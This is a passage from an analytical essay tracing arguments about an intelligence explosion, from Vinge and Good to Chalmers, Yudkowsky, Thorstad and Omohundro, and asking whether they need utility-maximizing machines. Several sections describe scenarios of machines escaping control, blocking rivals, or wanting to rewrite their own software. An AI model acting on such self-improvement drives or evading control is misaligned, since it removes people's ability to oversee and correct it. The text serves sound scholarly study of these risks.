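Vinge's picture of a superhuman mind draws on the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's description of the mind as a society of many simpler agents. Vinge thought a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be such a society with some very competent members. Its parts would communicate at widely varying speeds, some far faster than speech. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and the self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. In a 1996 essay attached to his 1998 replies, Vinge compares these minds to bacteria, which pass genes to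 one another across a wide range of types, and to companies, which combine and break up while most of the people and knowledge survive. He imagines a worldwide system with billions of nodes, where a very large mind might form to work on one hard problem and then separate into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size.

This is difficult to reconcile with an expected-utility maximizer, which needs a single consistent set of preferences. A network of three components might decide by majority vote between designs A, B and C. Suppose the first component's ranking is A > B > C, the second's is B > C > A, and the third's is C > A > B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three components prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The network's preferences therefore form a cycle, like those of the diner with the pizzas, and no utility function fits them. The network could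 still be a superb designer if all three designs are better than anything people can produce.

Merging also makes it hard to describe a mind by one fixed utility function. If a mind that cares mostly about mathematics joins one that cares mostly about exploring space, the combined mind might give each aim half the weight. Merging with a third mind would change the weights again. An observer might be able to describe the mind as a maximizer at any given moment, but would need a different utility function after each merger.

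On the interface route, the superhuman mind is a person enhanced by a computer interface. That person would keep their human preferences, which may be as inconsistent as those of the engineers who ran the design program. Vinge wrote that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced person, because evolution has taught people to see competition as deadly.

A defender of the maximizer picture could reply that competition eventually produces coherent agents, because a network whose parts block one another will lose to one that has settled its internal disputes. That may be right, but it is a prediction about which minds survive, and a network could do a great deal of designing before it came true. Vinge later moved a little towards a single decision-maker. In 1998 he suggested that a superhuman mind might have an "apex agent", not much deeper than a human being, which made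 decisions using the work of a vast society below it, though he did not say that this agent's preferences would be consistent.

### Speed and foresight are separate claims

Vinge claims that change will be very fast after superhuman intelligence arrives, and that people cannot foresee what the world will then be like. Readers easily confuse these claims, but either could be true without the other. If superhuman minds took ten thousand years to remake the world, we might still be unable to foresee the result. An economy of software brains that doubled its output every few months, as in Hanson's model, would change very quickly, but economists could still analyze it with ordinary methods.

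Yudkowsky made a similar separation in "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a moderate core claim and a stronger one.

Kurzweil is the main advocate of "accelerating change". Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from the recent past. In the strong form of the theory, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. According to the forum LessWrong, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is 2045. This kind of acceleration doesn't need a superhuman mind, because cheaper computers could help people design still cheaper ones for a century without any machine becoming smarter than its users.

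Vinge's school of thought about the Singularity is called the "event horizon". It holds that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that the future will be different in kind when technology improves on their intelligence. The strong version of the claim is that you would also have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable.

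Yudkowsky attributes the "intelligence explosion" to Good and himself. Its core claim is Good's feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and that this leads rapidly to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099, for example, assumes that superhuman minds will not speed up hardware progress and that we can predict what they will do. Utility does not appear in any of the claims, core or strong.

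Yudkowsky says that "Singularity" originally meant the event horizon. That fits the 1983 passage well but the 1993 essay less well, because in the essay Vinge bases his dates on a hardware trend and his account of speed on an intellectual runaway. He is also inconsistent about which part matters most, calling superhumanity the essence of the Singularity in one place and the runaway its essence in another.

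The strong version of unpredictability would also undermine Vinge's own case, because if nobody can know anything about what superhuman minds will do, nobody can know that they will quickly create more intelligent successors. In a 1995 *Wired* passage collected by Elon University, he still called things beyond the Singularity "completely unknowable". By 1998 he was making the milder claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before, and he added that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but only the milder one is compatible with his argument for speed.

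The strong claim is also incompatible with the later practice of predicting a superintelligence's behaviour from rational choice theory. Omohundro and others assume that a superintelligent machine will choose consistently and then work out what it will do, which is impossible if its conduct is absolutely unpredictable. The milder claim allows some prediction. A spectator who cannot guess the chess computer Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will avoid checkmate if it can, because he knows that it is designed to win and plays well. With a superintelligence, he may know only that it is good at achieving its goals. He can infer from rational choice theory that its choices will be consistent, but not what its goals are, so he also needs some reason to think that a particular behaviour would serve almost any goal.

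So one cannot consistently accept both Vinge's strong claim and the maximizer forecasts. The mild claim and the speed argument are compatible with either view of rational choice.

### How fast? The exchange of September 1998

Critics tested both claims in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea because conversations about it rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. Anyone could then join in for two weeks in September on the Extropians mailing list, where many of the period's transhumanists met.

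In posts from 1998 (Finney, Hanson and colleagues), Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress goes faster when processors go faster. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until a century ago, while the processors involved, human brains, ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress.

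Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that computing power might have to pass a threshold before it mattered. If computers had problem-solving methods as good as ours and thousands or billions of times humanity's total computing power, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Hanson replied that at its present growth rate, computing power would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge. Finney also suspected that laboratories might produce new ideas faster than society could absorb them, which Hanson thought had been true for a long time.

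Yudkowsky defended the fastest version. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far it has already gone, so progress accelerates. Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky objected that Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with him, and Hanson asked why, in that case, he could find no published analysis. Yudkowsky's confidence came partly from his view of his own abilities. Given a computer as powerful as the brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could create a superhuman intelligence within five years, with the Singularity following between an hour and a year later. He cited his knowledge of programming and cognitive science, which is weak evidence for anyone else but does not rely on utility theory.

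Max More readily accepted that human-level AI was possible, but he doubted that it would lead rapidly to superintelligence or that superintelligence would immediately transform the world. He pointed out that many human-level minds already study intelligence and have not produced smarter people. Faster minds, he argued, would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms, so he expected a "surge" in progress instead of a Singularity. His comparison with human scientists is not quite fair, since they cannot rewrite a brain as programmers can rewrite software. His point about experiments is harder to answer, because Vinge's argument relies on mental simulation replacing physical trials.

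Vinge replied that most people he met found human-level AI harder to believe in than the jump beyond it. He still expected a very fast transition, but hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He also described how the whole idea might fail. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which he did not claim was true, the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to what the software can do, and large systems would keep failing because of their complexity.

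Vinge also ranked the possibilities, though he called doing so foolish. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution", in which a superhuman intelligence arises from many small processors in a network. The second most likely was that there would be no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle takeoff in which civilization itself becomes the superhuman being. The outcome he ranked first was therefore a very fast takeoff in which it is unclear that there would be one agent with one set of preferences. In Vinge (2005), *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he still rated the Singularity the most likely future apart from the disasters.

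Hanson was disappointed. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about timing. This was a little harsh, since Vinge did give reasons, but Vinge never used the analogy with evolution to estimate how much faster each step would be.

### Can people understand posthumans?

Some members of the list thought it was pointless to try to understand posthumans, the beings who would come after us. In July 1998 Dan Clemmensen had written that nobody could assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do, unless physics forbade it. Hanson replied that this seemed clearly false if taken literally. When James Ganong compared us to children trying to understand adults, Hanson answered that children work at understanding adults full time, and nearly all of them succeed. That answer doesn't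 settle much, because children's brains mature while they are learning.

Finney responded to the comparison between people and insects by arguing that people might predict some simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts. A butterfly does not understand human society, but it flies away from large animals, including some people who really are trying to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have done well out of living with us. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be of this simple kind. Hanson himself argued that people differ from animals because a creature with a human level of general understanding can grasp the workings of higher minds, at least in outline. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer, and that this view had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

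Damien Sullivan thought the supposedly unimaginable future was already familiar. He wrote that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747, and that a chief executive's decisions depend on far more thinking than one person can do. He considered companies and markets superintelligences of a sort, which meant that the Singularity had happened or was under way. He mentioned rationality in his post only as something posthumans might lack. He expected direct links between minds to make organizations more efficient but doubted they would make them perfectly rational, since the parts of a single brain are linked directly and people still make mistakes and contradict themselves.

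Others were less serious. Mike Lorrey remarked that some people must already find internet civilization superhumanly incomprehensible, and the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick replied that this was no doubt why they called its members geeks and nerds. Mitchell Porter said he had flipped a coin to decide whether a superintelligence would be comprehensible, and the answer was no. Yudkowsky wrote a parody of scripture in which each man sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession. The mathematician finds it unknowable, and the economist finds it much like earlier revolutions. The actual disagreements also came largely from differences in profession.

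The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closest to the later maximizer picture. In his comment for Hanson's discussion, he argued that if several superintelligent agents competed, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. If one set of values became dominant, he expected the world to settle into whatever state contained the most utility according to those values. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, a precursor of the paperclip maximizer, except that it was hard to see why anyone would build one. These arguments concern what happens once superintelligence exists. To explain why progress might be quick, Bostrom pointed to computer hardware, molecular manufacturing and the copying of human brains.

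## Whether each improvement makes the next one faster

Neither Good nor Vinge gave a figure for how much each improvement would help with the next. Good left this premise unstated, and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that Vinge's 1993 essay contains no quantitative model. Other writers tried to fill the gap with equations that relate the design ability, money and hardware used to build a machine to how much better that machine is. We can check each equation for a term that represents the machine's goals.

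### A simple growth law

Suppose that I is the capability of the best machines, measured on some scale, and that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = c × I^k

Here c is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent k describes the returns to improvement. When k is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year. When k is less than 1, the percentage shrinks as the machines get better, and when k is more than 1, it rises.

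Small changes in the exponent k greatly change how fast I grows. Suppose I and c both equal 1 at the start, and time is measured in years. If k is 0.5, then I = (1 + t/2)², which reaches 36 after ten years. If k is 1, then I = e^t, which reaches about 22,000 after ten years. If k is 2, then I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year. For any k above 1, I becomes infinite after 1/(k − 1) years, so a k of 1.1 takes ten years.

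An intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to become infinite. If a thousandfold gain is enough to leave people far behind, it takes 61 years when k is 0.5, seven years when k is 1, and just under one year when k is 2. Low returns therefore don't rule out an explosion in the long run, but they make a fast takeoff harder. The constant c also matters, since raising it to 100 would cut the 61 years to about seven months.

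Motives can affect this law in a limited way. If the machines, or the people who run them, devote only half the available effort to design, c is half as large, and capability for k = 2 becomes infinite after two years instead of one. The shape of the curve changes only if the share of effort changes as capability rises. For example, if that share halved every time capability doubled, an exponent of 2 would in effect become 1.

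Something similar may have happened to the human population. The economist Michael Kremer modelled history as a loop in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so the population grows at a rate proportional to its square. According to Sandberg, several researchers found that a curve of this type fitted the historical data well until about 1970. One explanation he reports for the change is that parents began to have fewer children and invest more in each. What people want can therefore affect how fast a population grows, but a demographer can describe this change without assuming that anyone has a consistent utility function.

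### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out a series of milestones for AI. He considered a general theory of problem solving the worst bottleneck, and thought it might take anywhere from one to fifty years. A machine that could usefully work on improving itself would come after that. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to do this, and Douglas Lenat had not yet got his program Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

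Solomonoff's equations start later, when machines have roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Let C be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with C = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI. Then

dC/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × C

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as money can buy new machine members. The second means that a bigger community makes computing cheaper more quickly. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the power a dollar buys doubles every four years when C is 1. Together the equations give

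dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

When C is large, the C² term dominates, so this is the growth law with an exponent of 2.

Solomonoff calculated how long C takes to become infinite at different rates of spending. If R is 1, meaning a year's spending at the initial price would buy a machine community as large as the human one, it takes 4.62 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and at a hundredth it takes 21.51 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays this by only about 17 years, because the falling price of computing eventually makes up for the smaller budget.

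He also put dollar figures on this, guessing that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million after forty more years of falling prices. If somebody then spent $10 million a year, the "infinity point" would be about 11 years away. On these figures, most of the growth would come near the end, with the community reaching ten times its original size about fourteen months before the infinity point and a hundred times about six weeks before.

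Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid. But he thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely, and he compared the result to getting relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

He saw that everything depended on computing costs continuing to fall. They had fallen only because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies that nobody had discovered yet, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past." In his second equation, he also assumes, without discussing it, that progress is proportional to the number of researchers no matter how much they have already discovered, which means that ideas never get harder to find.

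The machines in these equations have no preferences, and R is a spending decision that people make. Solomonoff brings up values only when he discusses what very intelligent machines might do for us. A machine that forecasts social events might find several predictions that would each come true if published, including one in which many people get hurt and one in which nobody does. He suggests giving the machine ethical guidelines for choosing among them, or letting a person choose.

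### A series that adds up to four years

In the mailing-list message *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay "Staring Into The Singularity" as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. Chalmers quotes the essay's short version of the speed explosion, in which computing speed takes 2 years to double, then 1 year, then half a year, and so on, for a total of 4 years.

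The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of design work. If each doubling instead takes 50 per cent more work than the last, the intervals are 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to 8 years. If each takes twice as much work as the last, every interval is 2 years and growth is exponential. If each takes three times as much, the intervals get longer. So the argument still holds if ideas get harder to find, as long as the difficulty grows more slowly than the designers' speed.

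The series also leaves out the time it takes to build each machine. If every new generation of chips needs six months in a factory, a thousandfold increase in speed takes about nine years. That is still very fast, but speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

Yudkowsky later doubted such a direct link between computer speed and progress. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, he asked how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they could use only computers from 1998. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to fall back to about its 1998 level. Chalmers adds that Yudkowsky had used hardware trends to predict a Singularity by 2021, but that the essay is now labeled "obsolete" and that in later work he endorses neither the estimate nor the argument behind it. The series does not depend on what the designers value, as long as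 they keep designing.

### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, links computer power to what he calls "world knowledge". He writes W for knowledge and V for computer speed and memory, and begins by assuming that

V = e^W

His reason is that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. A better algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a better chip layout might double the computing done by a given number of circuits, and a better manufacturing process might double the number of circuits that fit in a given space. Together, the three would make the computer eight times as effective.

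He then considers who produces the knowledge:

- People working alone at a steady pace: dW/dt = 1, so V = e^t. This is ordinary exponential growth, like Moore's law.
- Computers working alone: dW/dt = V, so V = −1/t. Here time runs up to zero from negative values, and V becomes infinite at zero.
- People and computers together: dW/dt = 1 + V, so V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). This also becomes infinite at zero.

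Moravec considered the third case the most realistic. In that case, an explosion would be hard to foresee. If Moore's law doubles computer power every two years, then fourteen years before the infinity the combined curve is less than 1 per cent above the curve for people alone, so no data on past computer performance could distinguish the two curves at that point.

Moravec called his starting assumption "surely too optimistic" because some new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. He tried weaker assumptions, such as V = e^√W, where V is computer power and W is knowledge, but knowledge still became infinite in a finite time. Growth was exponential only when he made computer power proportional to knowledge. If computer power grows as the square of knowledge, perhaps because the number of computers and the power of each both grow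 in proportion to it, the infinity returns. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec recalled his surprise that an exponent of 2 was enough.

This mostly shows how easily equations of this kind produce infinities, not that an explosion is likely whatever the details. Sandberg makes the same point about growth models in general and says the real issue is whether a model that closely matches reality can produce them. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. Finney objected on the Extropians list that diminishing returns would set in and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste effort. Hanson thought the more serious problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

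Neither these objections nor Moravec's equations involve the computers' goals. W grows the same way whether the computers want knowledge or people have set them to work on it.

### Hanson's reluctant investors

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had already tried to analyze the economics properly. He asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively, and treated this as a question about investment.

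People invest only if the return makes it worth postponing consumption, and they want a higher return when they expect to be richer later. With Hanson's standard values, his condition for the supply of capital to meet the demand simplifies to

A = (p − n) / (i − s)

A is the yearly return, to investors and everyone else, on the least attractive project that anyone undertakes. People discount the future at a rate p of about 3 per cent, and population growth, n, was then 1.4 per cent. Investors keep a fraction i of the return, and Hanson somewhat arbitrarily set i at 0.5. A fraction s of capital goes into making more capital.

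Hanson estimated that s was 0.34 in 1995, which gives a return of 10 per cent and total growth of 3.4 per cent a year. If s rose to 0.49, the return would have to be 160 per cent, and the economy would grow by 78 per cent a year. Explosive growth is possible in this model, but only if even the worst investment in the world becomes extremely productive.

Hanson thought that hardly any single technology could bring fast growth by itself. If a technology makes a moderate number of projects more profitable, rival investors spend the extra profit racing to be first. Bottlenecks also limit the gains. Even if producing electricity cost almost nothing, consumers would still pay for its transport, which made up most of the price. He estimated that all new technologies combined might bring fast growth in about a century and a half.

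Unlike the other early models, Hanson's contains a utility function, which describes human investors. He derives the supply of capital by assuming that they maximize expected utility over time, with utility equal to the logarithm of consumption. Here expected utility theory supports the case against a sudden explosion, because it explains why people need high returns before they will save more. If people don't maximize expected utility, this part of Hanson's argument is weaker, and an explosion is no less likely. His point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on how investors choose.

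Machines that could do any skilled work may be a broad enough technology to meet Hanson's condition. Almost every project needs skilled labour, so these machines would improve almost every project at once. In Hanson's own model of that case, world output might double within months.

### Chalmers's missing premise

Chalmers made the premise about returns explicit. In his notation, AI₁ is the first AI more intelligent than any human, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. He assumes that each machine in the sequence creates another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. If the sequence continues, it eventually reaches superintelligence.

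He justifies the step from each machine to the next with what he calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For his argument, it is enough that this holds for just one class of systems over, say, a hundred steps.

Chalmers lists three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish. If, for example, a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

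The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, approaches a limit. In his reply to critics, Chalmers pointed out that he had ruled this out by requiring every step to be at least δ. This is logically correct but doesn't do much to answer McDermott, because someone who expects diminishing returns will doubt that the steps have a minimum size.

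The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, such as a logarithmic one. Computer chess is an example. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, observes that the ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line for more than thirty years while computing capacity and algorithm performance grew exponentially, and uses this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But on this rating scale, a player 100 points ahead of another expects to win 64 per cent of their games, so every extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. The programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rose exponentially. An explosion depends on how much each gain helps in designing the next machine, which chess ratings don't measure on any scale.

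Chalmers's premise specifies the gain per generation but not how long a generation takes. To argue that the explosion would be rapid, he adds that machines more intelligent than people will run on much faster hardware. Hanson had objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that scores rise by about three points a decade, so three centuries would add only 90 points, which is far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

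He deals with the machines' motives separately, among the defeaters, and the proportionality thesis concerns only what they are able to design.

### The nuclear pile and the rational agency

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls the same issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

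The number of neutrons took two minutes to double because about 0.6 per cent of them came from the delayed breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to reach a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been 1,200 times as fast, with the same return per generation. An AI that rewrites its own software resembles the immediate neutrons, and one that has to wait for a new chip factory resembles the delayed ones.

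Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In the "intelligence fizzle", exponentially more work brings only steady gains, because the easy discoveries run out. In the "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI uses each improvement to make the next one much sooner, starting with software and hardware it can get immediately.

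His main argument for an explosion comes from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more natural selection. He also argues that people have never been able to use the profits of farming, science or computers to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could improve its own hardware. He admits that his short version of the evolutionary argument is "incredibly oversimplified". Even if the argument is right about evolution, it may not apply to AI, because engineers work quite differently from natural selection, and problems that were easy for one could be hard for the other.

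Maximization does appear in Yudkowsky's approach. He proposes to study a rational agency (a single agent or a well-coordinated group) that tries to improve itself as fast as possible, and to set aside the possibility that an AI might not want to. This assumption gives him an upper limit on the speed of improvement. If even such an agency could improve only slowly, nobody would need to design an AI that prefers to go slowly. The assumption doesn't require that most AIs would try to improve as fast as possible.

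Actual progress may therefore fall short of this limit if no real AI maximizes anything, but the limit itself would not change. Yudkowsky treats the claims about AIs' utility functions as separate theses and summarizes them briefly before returning to growth.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the assumptions about growth. He points out that at 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, so most advocates assume much faster growth. In Bostrom's 2014 model, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

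Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing along the same curve. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a fair warning against extending curves, but it has less force against arguments that include a reason for the acceleration, such as Solomonoff's and Chalmers's. Kremer, however, also had a reason for the acceleration in population growth.

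Thorstad's most detailed evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Productivity also fell in semiconductor research, by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by spending far more money and hiring far more people.

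An eighteenfold fall does not rule out a speed explosion, because the research needed for each doubling of chip power grew much more slowly than the speed of the computers. If chips doubled in power every two years, that period contained about 21 doublings, so each needed only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. With that figure, the doublings in Yudkowsky's 1996 series take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, and their total rises from 4 years to about 4.7.

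This calculation still assumes that faster computers speed up every part of the research equally, and I. J. Good's successors are more vulnerable on that point. If some part of the work, such as building a factory or running a physical experiment, can't go faster, it eventually determines the pace. Thorstad also argues from physical limits, and he reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, while most of the rest think it already has. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near them. He may well be right, but this bears on how far improvement could go, not how quickly.

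Thorstad, like the people he criticizes, argues about research, factories and physics. Someone could accept his whole case and still believe that a superintelligence, if it ever existed, would maximize expected utility.

### Software on a fixed stock of chips

If hardware stops improving, an explosion has to come from software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that do all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays the same. Their returns parameter, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

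When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, their extra work more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the research, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, it slows down. In the simplest version of this model, r and the exponent in the growth law are related by

k = 2 − 1/r

If r is 0.5, k is 0 and software improves by the same absolute amount each year. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is 2, k is 1.5 and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. The chip industry's record corresponds to an r of about 5, but r for software can't be inferred from that.

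Eth and Davidson concluded from past progress in software that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden later guessed that such an explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten. The biggest uncertainty is probably how much the need for experiments would slow progress, since doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips would halve the number of tests each could run.

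The AI researchers in this model need to be productive, and r measures how much their work achieves. They could be programs like the one that designs computers for a team of engineers, which has a goal for each project and no preferences about anything else.

A company could hand over a good deal of its research to AI without learning the value of r. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would take 75 per cent of the original time, making it only about a third faster. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

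So if research at such a company had not doubled in speed, that would be only weak evidence against an explosion. A rise in AI's share of the work would also be only weak evidence for one, because that share doesn't measure how much each improvement helps with the next.

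## Why a machine that could build a better machine would do so

The growth equations all assume that the machines keep designing. Good's stated premises don't guarantee this, because they show only that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. It might not do so, just as an engineer who could design a better bridge than any now standing might choose not to.

Chalmers says we should expect ever more intelligent machines if each machine does what it is capable of. He holds that someone who has the capacity to do a thing will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. An argument that moves from "could" to "would" therefore needs a motive as a premise. The motive might be the owners' wish for a better machine, their fear of what rivals will do, or a wish of the machine's own.

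### Owners who ask for the next machine

Good argued in 1959 that people would put the machine to work building a better one. This requires people to want a better machine and the existing one to do as they ask, but it doesn't require the machine to want anything.

Present-day AI seems to be roughly like this. The essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* describes current systems as applying their intelligence to a task when somebody prompts them or gives them a role. Training adjusts their parameters to make them better at predicting text, answering questions and following instructions. Unlike evolution in animals, it does not select for survival. If this is right, such systems have no drive to build successors, but their owners can tell them to. AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones.

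The owners don't have to repeat the instruction for every generation. The engineers with the design program could write a short script that uses it to generate a new design program, tests the result on a fixed set of problems, installs it if it scores higher, and starts again. This would be faster than having people carry out each step, and nobody would have to supervise it, but no program in the chain would prefer one future to another.

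Because such a script tests programs on a fixed set of problems, later programs might become very good at those problems and no better at anything else, and the script would not detect this. The engineers would have to come back and write a harder test. They would also have to return if the next improvement needed a new chip as well as new software.

Chalmers considers AI that answers questions or carries out specified tasks but has no goals of its own. He is unsure that anyone can build it, and says that any explosion involving such systems would be "correspondingly limited". He also doesn't expect AI to stay limited to such systems, because somebody will eventually make AI with abilities like ours, if only by copying brains. The limit on the explosion is plausible if these systems lack some ability that research needs, but less so if they lack only goals, which their owners can supply.

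### Rivals who make it costly to stop

Owners might also decide to stop building better machines. Vinge argued that competition would prevent this. Chalmers heard the same reasoning when he discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Military Academy. Someone asked whether the government might try to prevent an explosion, and the consensus was that it would not, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to reach one first. One group's opinion is weak evidence of what a government would do.

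Suppose two governments can each press on or hold back, and each ranks the outcomes like this, from best to worst:

1. We press on and they hold back.
2. Both hold back.
3. Both press on.
4. We hold back and they press on.

Each government does better by its own ranking if it continues, whatever the other does. So both continue, although both would prefer that neither did. The argument uses only the order of the outcomes, not their probabilities or how much better one is than another.

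It does depend on the order. A government that believed the machine would escape everyone's control might rank "both hold back" first. If both governments believed this, each would hold back as long as it was confident the other was doing the same.

Competition also makes an explosion more likely by increasing the number of attempts. If twenty projects reach the threshold, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of letting its system improve without limit, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent. Chalmers describes a similar argument, in which a single machine that greatly values creating more intelligent machines is enough to make the explosion inevitable. He accepts that this may be correct if that machine is the first of its kind, but if it comes later, other advanced systems may keep it under control. The 88 per cent figure therefore holds only if the other nineteen projects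 do not interfere.

### When the motive is missing

Chalmers sets aside "defeaters", which are whatever stops a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. Some are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People might stop wanting to build advanced AI as it comes closer, or pass laws against it. Machines more intelligent than people might be disinclined to create successors because we designed them that way, or because they were intelligent enough to see that doing so was against their interests. They might also prevent anyone else from doing it.

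He thinks obstacles of this kind are more serious than diminishing returns or a ceiling on intelligence, and that motivational defeaters are the most likely. He adds that it is far from obvious there will be any.

Chalmers's conclusion is therefore weaker than it sounds. By definition, a system with no defeaters in its way uses its capacities, so his argument gets from "could" to "would" by setting aside every case in which the step fails. If the first machine more intelligent than any human refused to build another, and nobody else could build one, all of his premises might still be true and superintelligence would never arrive. Anyone who wants a forecast has to add an estimate of what people and machines will want, and Chalmers says only that questions about their motivations are hard to answer.

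### Omohundro's reason for the machine to want it

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that the machine itself would have a motive to build a better one. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on an AI that could understand its own behaviour and change itself. At a conference in San Francisco in September 2007, he quoted Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine, then claimed, as Good had not, that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*).

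The argument has four steps:

1. The agent has a goal, and it chooses the act that it expects to serve the goal best.
2. One of the acts open to it is to change its own software or hardware.
3. A change that makes it more efficient, or quicker to learn, helps with everything it does from then on.
4. So for almost any goal, such a change will often be the best act available.

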